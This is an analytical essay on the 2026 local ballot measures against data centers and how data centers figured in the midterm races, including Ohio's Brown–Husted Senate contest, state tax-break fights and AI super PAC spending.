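Many outlets and groups also simplified the result in the same way. According to the summary at the top of Arria's article, voters approved 40 of 41 measures "to rein in data centers". By Bonatesta's list, only 28 of the 41 measures limited or opposed data centers. Voters approved 27 of those and rejected 13 measures that favored data centers. Fox Business likewise wrote that measures "targeting data centers passed overwhelmingly", though in Boulder City and Wilmington opponents of data centers won by voting a measure down.

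Common Dreams described its 44 measures as attempts to pause or ban construction. Mahoney wrote that every measure except Harwood's had banned data centers or halted all planned ones. But only 20 of Bonatesta's 41 measures were bans or moratoriums, and nine of the others were advisory.

Bloomberg's headline, as Political Wire quoted it, was that only one town had voted "in favor of data centers", but voters in that town, Harwood, had turned down an extra review step. The media reform group Free Press exaggerated more, in the other direction, when it reprinted a Tech Policy Press article under a new title, Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere* (2026), although the article itself says "almost every place".

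Eastman gave the most careful description, writing that voters had either backed restrictions or rejected pro-development measures everywhere except Harwood. These slips don't follow political lines. They seem to be the ordinary result of summarizing a dozen kinds of ballot question in one sentence.

Arria also reported that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before November. By McCauley's count, voters had decided only six ballot measures in 2026 before then, so local officials must have adopted nearly all of those restrictions themselves. Stories about a voter revolt left out most of these earlier decisions.

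The agreement between outlets is weak evidence of what their readers think. Because 40 results went one way and only one went the other, Fox Business and Common Dreams would have named the same winner even if their audiences disagreed completely. People also read outlets whose politics they don't share, and The New American's readers are a small and unusual part of the Republican electorate. Exit polls are far better evidence of Republican voters' views than any conservative headline.

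### Which complaint came first

Fox Business put electricity costs first and Capital B put utility costs first, so these articles don't fit a simple split in which the right worries about bills and the left about the environment. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time" he knocked on doors.

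The other left-wing outlets put environmental harm first. Arria listed environmental impact, water, noise and possible health risks as the reasons for opposition, and The Intercept's summary referred to "water-sucking, heat-spewing data centers". Neither included bills, which came top in TrueDot's survey. This emphasis fits surveys in which Democrats gave the environment greater weight, but a handful of articles can't establish a pattern.

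The order of complaints in a summary can also be close to arbitrary. Fox Business wrote two summaries of Betz's article. One listed electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure, and the other listed energy bills, land use and the economic impact of AI. Only one included local control, which mattered so much in Mount Orab.

Capital B and Fox Business agreed most closely on who should decide whether data centers get built, though they drew on different histories. Mahoney traced the movement largely to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups including Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight. He wrote that Black environmental activists had for generations demanded protection from pollution and "a meaningful say" in whether polluting facilities get built near them. Nick Owens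 and his neighbors in Brown County, Ohio, wanted much the same thing.

The Memphis story fits Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have long fought pollution. It is less convincing as the origin of the November results, since more than half of the measures were in Ohio and Conserve Ohio grew out of a secret land sale in a rural village. Mahoney also wrote that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color. That could be true of existing sites even as developers move into the mostly white countryside, but then the towns that voted in November aren't typical of places that already have data centers.

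### A rebuke of Trump?

Writers on both the left and the right treated the vote as a defeat for Trump or his party. Kyrylenko's headline called it a rebuke of Trump's "technocratic agenda", meaning government by technical experts, and the summary described a gulf between Washington's ambitions and "the will of ordinary Americans". The Intercept and Truthout presented the vote on data centers as part of a larger Republican defeat.

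Trump had backed the industry, so a Republican town that voted against data centers was opposing something he wanted. But its voters had not necessarily turned against Trump, since Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted mostly for Republican candidates. Many of them seem to have disliked the buildings without blaming the president for them.

"Big Tech" was a more popular target. The phrase appears in headlines from both Common Dreams and Legal Insurrection, and right-wing populists had been using it for months. After Port Washington's vote in April, *Republicans must reject Big Tech land grabs or start losing elections*, a column on the conservative site The Blaze, urged the party to defend "land sovereignty" and warned of further defeats if it didn't. Seven months later, left-wing groups argued that data centers had cost Republicans votes, and welcomed it.

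Ruddock also judged that the industry's own campaign spending had achieved little. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona.

Right-wing outlets did not all celebrate the result. Kyrylenko's headline and summary came closest to celebrating, because they put The New American on the side of the voters. Betz's were neutral, and Eastman's summary expressed worry. The clearest celebration came from Hard Reset, a newsletter critical of the tech industry, where Lansing (2026), in *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War*, described being "filled with hope" by towns that refused to give in. But Lansing also warned in the subtitle that the fight wasn't won, because companies were already working out how to win voters back.

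### Earthjustice Action's message to Democrats

Campaign groups have more reason than news outlets to claim an election result as a win for their cause, because they want something from the politicians who won. Two days after the election, Earthjustice Action, the political arm of the environmental law group Earthjustice, published a statement by its president, *Voters Have Spoken* (Dillen, 2026). Dillen wrote that opposition to data centers "gave Democrats their chance to transform the electoral map", and cited a long list of winning Democratic candidates.

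The statement doesn't mention Republican voters, even though most of the wins for the side favoring restrictions came in states Trump had carried. Common Dreams was also selective, though less so, in pairing the ballot results with wins for "anti-data-center candidates". Ruddock also began with Democratic winners, but cautioned that a single issue rarely decides statewide and national races.

Dillen went further, claiming that "no issue has activated more Americans" in the election. If "activated" means deciding votes, the claim conflicts with the polls. In NBC's exit poll, far more voters rated government corruption and the cost of living as crucial or major factors than data centers. Dillen accurately cited polling in which a majority called data centers a major factor, but TrueDot's experiment suggests that such questions make an issue look more important than it was. The claim is more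 plausible if "activated" means getting people to attend meetings and collect signatures, though nobody has counted volunteers across all the issues of 2026.

Polls by Climate Power and Marquette gave Democrats an edge on data centers, so the claim that the issue helped the party is easier to defend than the claim that it transformed the electoral map.

The Senate was about to vote on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill to speed up federal permits, and Dillen's statement asked Democrats not to pass it without major changes. Dillen argued that AI companies want power quickly, that burning gas on site is the fastest way to get it, and that their main remaining risk is whether enough gas will reach them. According to Dillen, the bill would remove that risk by exempting pipeline expansions from federal environmental review, weakening the power of states and tribes to object,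 and stopping courts from blocking projects. It would also help build transmission lines for clean energy, which Dillen supports, but those would take years, so gas-powered data centers would benefit first.

The November votes do little to support this argument about the bill, though it may be a good one. No local measure was about pipelines. Dillen wrote that voters wanted to stop "dirty data centers", but the Ohio bans make no exception for clean ones. A 100-megawatt campus run entirely on solar power would be as illegal in Sunbury as one that burned gas.

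Surveys support Dillen a little more, because voters in Climate Power's research preferred data centers powered by clean energy. But in TIPP's poll, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of building more power plants. A Republican who voted to keep a data center out of town might welcome a new gas pipeline somewhere else. Earthjustice Action could fairly tell senators that voters distrust data centers, but it had no evidence that the same coalition opposed this bill.

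### The view that America lost

In Legal Insurrection's summary of Eastman's article, China "may have been the biggest winner" of November 3. The reasoning is that AI needs computing power, which needs data centers, so each American town that refuses one makes it easier for a rival country to get ahead. The industry had made a similar case before Port Washington voted in April. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition told E&E News, in *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*, that if such votes spread, they would have "significant consequences" for the country's economic competitiveness and national security.

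How much the November votes helped China depends on what developers do next. If a company that loses in Wilmington builds the same data center in another county, the United States loses some time and perhaps some money, but hardly any computing power. Several of the measures were precautionary and stopped no known project. The warning becomes more serious if restrictions spread so widely that developers run out of suitable land and power. The 500 earlier bans and moratoriums make that easier to imagine. Neither Eastman's summary nor Tietz's comment includes an estimate of how many projects were canceled rather than moved.

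This argument is also about consequences, so it can be right even if every local complaint is justified. A resident may have good reason to vote against noise and higher bills, but many such votes together could harm the country. To rebut the argument, opponents would have to show that the data centers can go elsewhere, or that the country needs fewer of them than the industry plans to build.

Some conservatives drew a more conciliatory lesson. On November 8, the climate-skeptic blog Watts Up With That? ran *Voters Pull the Plug on Big Tech's AI Data Center Boom* (2026) by a guest author. It has the same headline as Eastman's and may well be a reprint, but the summary doesn't mention China. It told technology companies to deal with the burdens they impose on communities before expecting a welcome. That position leaves room for data centers on better terms and is hard to reconcile with a permanent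 ban.

### "The most bipartisan issue since beer"

Free Press reprinted Ruddock's article with a subtitle suggesting that opposition to data centers "might be" the most bipartisan issue since beer. The phrase fits the November results, but the comedian Charlie Berens had been using it since the spring.

The New York Times reporter Sabrina Tavernise, whose article RSN reprinted, heard the line from Berens at a meeting in Juneau, Wisconsin. This was probably the March 10 town hall announced in WisPolitics' *Community town hall featuring Charlie Berens to address data center impacts* (2026). About 400 people came, according to Daily Dodge's *Charlie Berens Speaks to "People's Town Hall"*. They were there because of Meta's $1 billion data center in Beaver Dam, and Berens criticized the shell companies and the nondisclosure agreement behind its approval. The organizers met in Juneau, eight miles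 away, because they couldn't find a venue in Beaver Dam.

Daily Dodge didn't quote the joke, but The Monroe Times gave a fuller version in *Cripes, a data center in SW Wisconsin?*, an article about a Sunday meeting in Potosi, at the other end of southern Wisconsin. *Democrat and Republican Voters United on Key Issue*, a Futurism article by Tangermann that helped spread the phrase in May, also placed it in the southwest of the state, at a March rally. Berens was speaking to groups all over Wisconsin at the time, so he very likely used the line more than once.

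In Potosi it was part of an appeal to stick together. Berens, who was drinking a beer as he spoke, told the crowd that technology companies wanted people to argue about cultural issues so that they wouldn't notice what was happening. After the line about beer, he said the only thing that scared those companies was Democrats, Republicans, farmers and bird watchers coming together. Berens is a comedian and was trying to build a coalition, so he was not a neutral judge of whether the crowd was united.

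The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, criticized Berens in *Wait a Manitowoc Minute, Charlie Berens Is a Data Center Hypocrite?*, pointing out that he had complained about Meta on Instagram, which Meta owns, and had built a career on videos that run through data centers. The charge has some force against anyone who wants no data centers anywhere, but Berens was asking only that Wisconsin towns decide for themselves and get the companies' promises in writing. In Potosi, Republican state representative Travis Tranel stopped Berens on his way out to dispute some of his facts. Berens went back to the stage, acknowledged that the state would monitor water use, and said he had got "a little too riffy".

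The joke was fairly accurate about Wisconsin in March. Charles Franklin told Tavernise there was "stunningly little difference" between the parties on data centers for such a polarized state. The gap between the parties in Marquette's polls widened over the summer, but majorities of both stayed on the same side.

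## Where candidates and lawmakers of the two parties agreed and parted

Republicans and Democrats in office agreed most easily that data centers should pay for the power equipment they need. They disagreed more, both within and between the parties, about whether to keep building data centers.

### The House vote on electricity costs

On September 16, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to stop other customers from paying for grid upgrades that data centers require. The three who voted against it were Democrats Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, had introduced the bill with Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, and a committee had approved it 52 to 0 in June.

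The bill would change little by itself. It would amend a 1978 federal law to make states consider a standard requiring very large users to pay for the upgrades they cause, but states could reject the standard. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate's energy committee, said the bill "does nothing to meaningfully address" rising costs. He had introduced a stricter bill that would require AI companies to finance the grid equipment they need. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, told Roll Call that the House bill was useful as a show of support for what states and towns were doing but would have limited direct effect.

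Members could vote for the bill whether they want many more data centers or none. A major data center lobbying group and companies such as Microsoft support this kind of ratepayer protection, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers* (2026). Evans told the House that the country has to build data centers to compete with China.

The timing also made a yes vote attractive. The House voted on what members expected to be their last day in Washington before the midterms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Passes Bill Aimed at Addressing Impact of Data Centers* (2026). Evans and Castor were both in close races, and so were many of the 35 Republicans and seven Democrats who co-sponsored the bill. House leaders also used a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority and doesn't allow amendments from the floor, so nobody had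 to vote on anything stronger. The 417 votes are good evidence that members of both parties feared looking indifferent to electricity bills, but weak evidence of what they would do about data centers if acting could hurt them politically.

Bills that went further had no comparable vote. GlobeSt had singled out one by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal as a case of overlap, but having two sponsors doesn't show how many of their colleagues would support it. Two days after the House vote, News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) described restrictions on giant data centers as a rare issue with huge support from both parties in Congress, and reported that critics of the industry saw no easy or obvious next step.

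### Bills in the states

State legislatures had been working on data centers for longer. In August 2025, Bernard (2025), in *Through 300+ Bills, US Lawmakers Juggle Data Center Priorities*, reviewed more than 300 state and federal bills from that year's session and the one before. Republicans were generally friendlier to data centers and Democrats more worried about them, but many sponsors didn't fit that pattern:

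| What the bill would do | Bills | Sponsors from the less likely party |
|---|---|---|
| Add or expand incentives for data centers | 131 | Over 60% had at least one Democrat |
| Cut incentives or deal with the harms | 160 | Just over half had at least one Republican |
| Limit the cost or strain on the power grid | 59 | Over 60% had at least one Republican |
| Protect the environment | Not given | One third had at least one Republican |

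Republican sponsors were much more common on bills about the grid than on bills about the environment, which matches the surveys in which Democratic voters were more likely to bring up the environment. The "at least one Republican" category includes both bills with one Republican sponsor and ten Democrats and bills that only Republicans sponsored, so the table shows that both parties wrote restrictive bills but not how often they wrote them together. Most of these bills predate the jump in public opposition in 2026, and many never became law.

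A recorded vote in Virginia's Senate is better evidence. Early in 2026, the chamber voted to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers, with 21 Democrats and seven Republicans in favor, according to Diaz and Levy (2026), in *Virginia’s starting to question whether its giant tax breaks for data centers*. That was every Democrat in the chamber and about a third of the Republicans. Unlike the House bill, repeal would have been expensive for the industry, at an estimated $1.6 billion a year.

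Republicans disagreed openly. Mark Obenshain said opponents of data centers had moved past "not in my backyard" and now wanted to build "absolutely nothing anywhere near anything". Richard Stuart thought repeal wouldn't slow the industry at all.

The main fight over the repeal was between two groups of Democrats. Democrats in the lower house wanted to keep the exemption, and Governor Abigail Spanberger's office was wary of breaking commitments to companies that had already invested. Louise Lucas, the Democrat who led the repeal effort, asked which spending the governor would rather cut, such as teachers' raises or childcare. In the end, Virginia kept the exemption but taxed the electricity that data centers use.

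### Whether to keep building

Trump remained the industry's most prominent supporter. In August he praised the jobs at data centers and warned that mayors and governors who refused the centers would be "left behind" because plenty of other places wanted them, according to ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026). He also admitted that data centers could use some help with public relations.

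Several Democrats, including Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez in Congress, wanted a temporary halt to construction. Hochul paused permits for new hyperscale sites in New York, and Abdul El-Sayed called for state and federal moratoriums days before winning the Democratic Senate primary in Michigan. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported El-Sayed's call and listed Republicans who had broken with Trump. In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for the state's open House seat. He promised in his ads to "stop data centers" and called for a federal ban, which went further than what most Democrats were asking for.

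In some races, Republicans attacked Democrats for being too friendly to the industry. Tom Tiffany, a close Trump ally running for governor of Wisconsin, called his opponent "data center David Crowley" in ads. Crowley had just beaten Francesca Hong, who wanted a moratorium, in the Democratic primary. In Pennsylvania, Republican Stacy Garrity accused Governor Josh Shapiro of being too welcoming to developers. Shapiro had spent years courting them but imposed new restrictions in August.

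Other Democrats kept defending construction or refused to halt it. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, was enthusiastic about data centers. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed the moratorium that the Democratic-controlled legislature had passed.

Sorting these politicians by what they wanted done, instead of by how they talked, gives this picture:

| Remedy | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
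| Ban or pause construction | Hochul, El-Sayed, Hong, Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | Gray; Abbott (until an audit of projects waiting for power) |
| End or pause tax breaks | Lucas; governors JB Pritzker (Illinois) and Katie Hobbs (Arizona) | Abbott; Ohio governor Mike DeWine; seven Virginia senators |
| Have states consider making data centers pay for grid upgrades | Almost every House Democrat who voted | Every House Republican who voted |
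| Keep building, or reject a halt | Polis, Mills | Trump |

Every row of the table includes people from both parties. The middle rows list the most people from each party, while very few Republicans are listed as supporting a ban. Gray was running in one of the most Republican states, where he had little need to win over Democrats, so he presumably thought his position would appeal to Republican primary voters.

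The table poorly reflects how common each view was, because reporters wrote about politicians who surprised them, not about Republicans who quietly agreed with Trump or Democrats who quietly agreed with Hochul.

### Sherrod Brown against Jon Husted

The Ohio Senate race was the biggest contest in which data centers became a main line of attack. Republican Jon Husted had helped bring several billion-dollar projects to Ohio as lieutenant governor from 2019 to 2025, when Governor Mike DeWine appointed him to the Senate seat JD Vance had left. His opponent, Sherrod Brown, had held Ohio's other Senate seat for three terms before losing it in 2024.

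Brown was slow to take up the issue. He had celebrated Amazon's investments in central Ohio a decade earlier, according to WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026), and the construction unions that back him want the work. The news site Signal Ohio reported that he overcame this reluctance only in July. A year before, the subject had "barely registered with candidates," according to Gearino's *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* (2026).

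Brown's first ad called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". It accused him of making "sweetheart tax deals" and speeding up approvals while residents' electricity bills exploded, Signal Ohio reported. A second July ad also attacked the tax breaks, and in a third, Brown promised to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity. In an August interview with the Statehouse News Bureau, he said that Husted had pushed the legislature to give the industry $2.5 billion in tax subsidies. The Marietta Times reported that Husted had backed tens of millions of dollars in tax breaks for past projects. The figures probably differ because Brown counted the statewide exemption and the newspaper counted only deals for particular projects.

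Husted first defended the industry. "If you're connected to a wire, you're using the data center," he said on a conservative podcast on July 22, adding that "we are the problem". He had a fair point about where demand comes from, but he was telling voters who were angry about their bills to blame themselves.

Husted soon changed course. One day after Brown released an ad, he introduced the Senate version of the House's electricity bill. The timing looks like a response to the ad, though he was adopting an existing idea, since the House committee had approved its version in June. In late July he said Ohio should stop granting the tax break he had once fiercely supported. He also said data center companies had "earned that backlash" by failing to explain the benefits or offer to pay local energy bills. His fellow Republicans pointed out that Brown had supported a project near Columbus in 2015.

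By August the two candidates had moved close together on data centers. Both wanted to end the tax break and make data centers pay for their power, and both said local people should decide whether to allow them. Neither supported a full halt. Husted thought the federal government should have little role in regulating data centers, while Brown also asked for safer treatment of their water and more openness about new projects. Voters who cared about the issue were left to choose mostly by the candidates' records or by which candidate they believed.

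Other Ohio candidates also adjusted their positions. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican running for governor, had repeatedly called the data center boom "a good thing" in 2025. In August he promised a plan to give residents free electricity, and told a private town hall that his view had changed quite a bit. Some attacks exaggerated opponents' records. In an ad, Representative Marcy Kaptur, a Toledo Democrat, accused her opponent of voting for more than $2 billion in tax breaks for data centers. Signal Ohio found that the vote was on the entire 2017 state budget, in which one of dozens of provisions slightly loosened the rules of an existing exemption.

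In mid-August the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which runs the party's Senate campaigns, warned AI companies in a memo that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and had become Brown's "de facto opponent". The NRSC wrote that if Husted lost because of data centers, politicians across the country would stay away from the next project. Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) first reported the memo and is the source of the second quotation.

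Other outlets treated the memo as strong evidence because a party committee rarely says in writing that an industry it favors is causing its candidate to lose. But the committee had a reason to make the danger sound large, since it wanted AI companies to act and wrote that politicians couldn't repair the industry's "toxic brand" alone. Blaming data centers was also easier than blaming an unpopular president or Husted himself. One Republican operative told Axios that party groups, including the NRSC, had raised money from technology companies for months without spending it to help candidates withstand the attacks.

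With 88 percent of the vote counted, Sherrod Brown led Jon Husted by 48.5 to 46.6 percent in a state that Trump had won by 11.2 points (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). Two Fox News polls in the summer had put Brown eight points ahead, while the NRSC's private polling showed a tie. Brown's 1.9-point lead was closer to the NRSC's figure.

### Crypto money, AI money and the Ohio race

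Brown told supporters in Toledo that the "crypto/data center crowd" was spending $30 million to beat him. The money came from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and later grew to more than $55 million, according to Davis-Diver (2026) in *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash*. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Fairshake wanted to keep Brown away from crypto regulation and had spent $40 million against him in 2024, before data centers were an issue.

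The largest sum linked to "Big Tech" in the race wasn't data center money, a distinction that Brown's phrase blurred to his advantage. The crypto and AI industries do share a donor, since the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs both Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, and Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC.

Spending tied more directly to AI was much smaller, and some of it helped Brown. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favors regulating AI, put $2.5 million into ads against Husted and Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). Citation Needed, a site that tracks crypto and AI money in politics, counted $89,500 in direct contributions to Husted from ten companies in the two industries and people associated with them. Total ad spending in the race passed $500 million.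 Fairshake's $55 million equals about a ninth of that, and the $2.5 million would be 0.5% even if all of it had gone to Ohio.

Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, also chose Ohio, along with Kansas and Wisconsin, to launch a campaign supporting data centers. It had about $50 million on hand at the end of August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The group said it would focus on the issue rather than particular races for now, although an ad praising data centers in Ohio that autumn would almost certainly bear on the Senate race.

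### Why AI groups held back in the general election

AI super PACs spent far more on the primaries than on contested races in the general election. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal campaign records that Leading the Future and its rival Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent $50.7 million on the primaries. About 42 percent of that, $21.3 million, went to supporting or opposing one Democratic candidate in New York, Alex Bores. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

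The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the groups paid for ads and mailers in Texas for candidates from both parties, though mainly Republicans, and that some of the ads didn't mention AI. Leading the Future had more success in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). That could mean that Republican voters were more open to its candidates, or that the group picked likelier winners in Republican races.

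Observers told Sledge that the groups pulled back because they had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI. That fits the timing, but so do other explanations. For example, a group that wants allies in both parties gains little by helping decide which one controls Congress, and it can build goodwill more cheaply with candidates in safe seats. Sledge's analysis also stops before the last days of the campaign, when more money often comes in.

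These networks disagreed mostly about how Congress should regulate AI, rather than where data centers should be built. Public First supports tighter rules than Leading the Future does, so money from AI companies did not always go toward supporting data centers. *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race* (Houghtaling, 2026) describes heavy spending by super PACs backed by Anthropic in the Ohio House race between Max Miller and Brian Poindexter, which likewise should not be assumed to show support for data centers.

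### Texas and Georgia

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had once called the state "the epicenter of AI development". After his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it the "wild west of data centers", he pushed to restrict data centers in rural areas and end their tax incentives, in addition to the pause he had ordered. Build American AI still presented Texas as a model and praised Abbott for making companies pay for what they consume. The industry's allies accepted tough talk from a governor as long as companies could keep building on terms they could afford.

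Georgia's Republicans had split earlier. The Republican-led legislature voted in 2024 to suspend the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers for two years, but Governor Brian Kemp, also a Republican, vetoed the bill. In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on the Public Service Commission, the elected body that regulates the state's electricity rates, after campaigning on rising bills. Those were among the first statewide races to suggest that electricity costs could sway voters, though voters angry about their bills weren't necessarily angry about data centers.

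In November 2026, Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio, which have many data centers and had long been under Republican control. Their platforms included hard-line stances on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

### Why one issue can't take the credit for a win

Brown led by 1.9 points, so Husted would have been narrowly ahead if one voter in every hundred had switched from Brown to him. Data centers could easily have moved that many people, but so could grocery prices, the war in Iran, Brown's decades in Ohio politics or half a billion dollars in advertising. Each could have been necessary for Brown's win, so it makes little sense to divide the credit among them.

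Close observers of the race named other causes first. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity. Signal Ohio's report on the result, *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026), attributed Brown's win to his emphasis on affordability. Electricity bills are part of affordability, so that explanation includes data centers without singling them out.

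Democrats also won Senate seats from Republicans in North Carolina, South Carolina and Texas, which suggests a national swing that would have helped Brown whatever his ads were about. Researchers could learn more by comparing races than by studying one, checking whether Democrats who campaigned against data centers did better than similar Democrats who didn't, after accounting for district and spending. The advertising analysis that Britschgi cited was a rough version of this comparison, and it found that Democrats who campaigned against data centers did worse. Abbott's defeat is another reason for caution, since he lost after moving toward the popular side of the issue.

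Likewise, a two-point win for Husted would not have shown that Ohioans accept data centers, especially since 21 local measures went against data centers the same day.

### Why voters didn't split neatly by party

Voters are "sorted" on an issue when their party is enough to predict their opinion. Republicans weren't sorted on data centers, and most opposed a local site despite Trump's support for building them. Three explanations for this have some support.

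The drawbacks of data centers are local and easy to notice. People can hear a cooling fan or read a power bill without a party telling them about the problem. This partly explains why Republicans were much more willing to accept data centers elsewhere in the country than near home. It can't be the whole explanation, because the drawbacks of wind farms are also local and easy to notice, and the parties have disagreed about wind farms for years.

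**Party leaders took positions late and disagreed within each party.** People often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust, but few candidates were talking about data centers in 2025. In 2026, among Republicans, Trump praised them, Abbott paused them and Gray promised to stop them. Among Democrats, Hochul and Polis took opposing sides.

The Marquette polls in Wisconsin only partly fit this explanation. Republican opposition rose as Trump promoted data centers, but it should have fallen if his position had decided theirs. The explanation works less well for Democrats, because a wide gap between the parties in Wisconsin had already appeared by February 2026, months before Brown's ads or Hochul's pause. Democratic voters seem to have turned against data centers before many of their leaders did. Some may have been reacting against Trump, who by then had been promoting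 the industry for more than half a year.

People can oppose the same thing without agreeing on what to do about it. The farmers and environmentalists in Murdock could both back a pause without agreeing on what should follow it. The House vote is the clearest example among politicians, because the bill was weak enough for both supporters and critics of construction to accept. This idea explains how a coalition stays together better than it explains why its members became angry. It also fits politicians better than local voters, because Republicans and Democrats in the Ohio towns that banned large data centers had to accept the same specific remedy, if only for their own town.

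If Republicans didn't follow Trump because they received conflicting signals, a clear and united Republican message could still persuade many of them. If visible local harms matter more, Republicans who live near a project should remain opposed despite such a message.

### Whether the issue will become partisan

Grist and The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, published forecasts that data centers may become a partisan issue. Opinion has moved in that direction. In late August, a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey cited by Roll Call found that 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed an AI data center in their community. The Hart Research poll found a Democratic advantage on the issue after the election, which gives Democrats a reason to keep raising it. If Democrats keep attacking data centers and Trump keeps defending them, some Republican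 voters will probably start to see opposition as a Democratic cause.

Opposition has so far grown in both parties, even as the gap between them has widened. The parties would split, as forecast, if Republicans began to move back toward support, and more of them might do so if a Democratic Congress proposed a national moratorium. Republican candidates have reasons to resist that move. Husted, Abbott and Ramaswamy all distanced themselves from data centers because they thought the projects were unpopular with their own voters or with voters they needed. All three lost. Other Republicans could conclude that the three should have changed sides sooner, or that changing sides doesn't help.

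Most of the winners can't do much before January, when the new governors and the new Congress take office. Earthjustice Action has already pressed Democratic leaders on the federal permitting bill, and Climate Power has pressed them on clean energy. The Senate version of the electricity bill loses its lead sponsor with the defeat of Husted, a Republican. Any senator can take it over, and it would be among the easiest data center bills to revive because it got 417 votes in the House.
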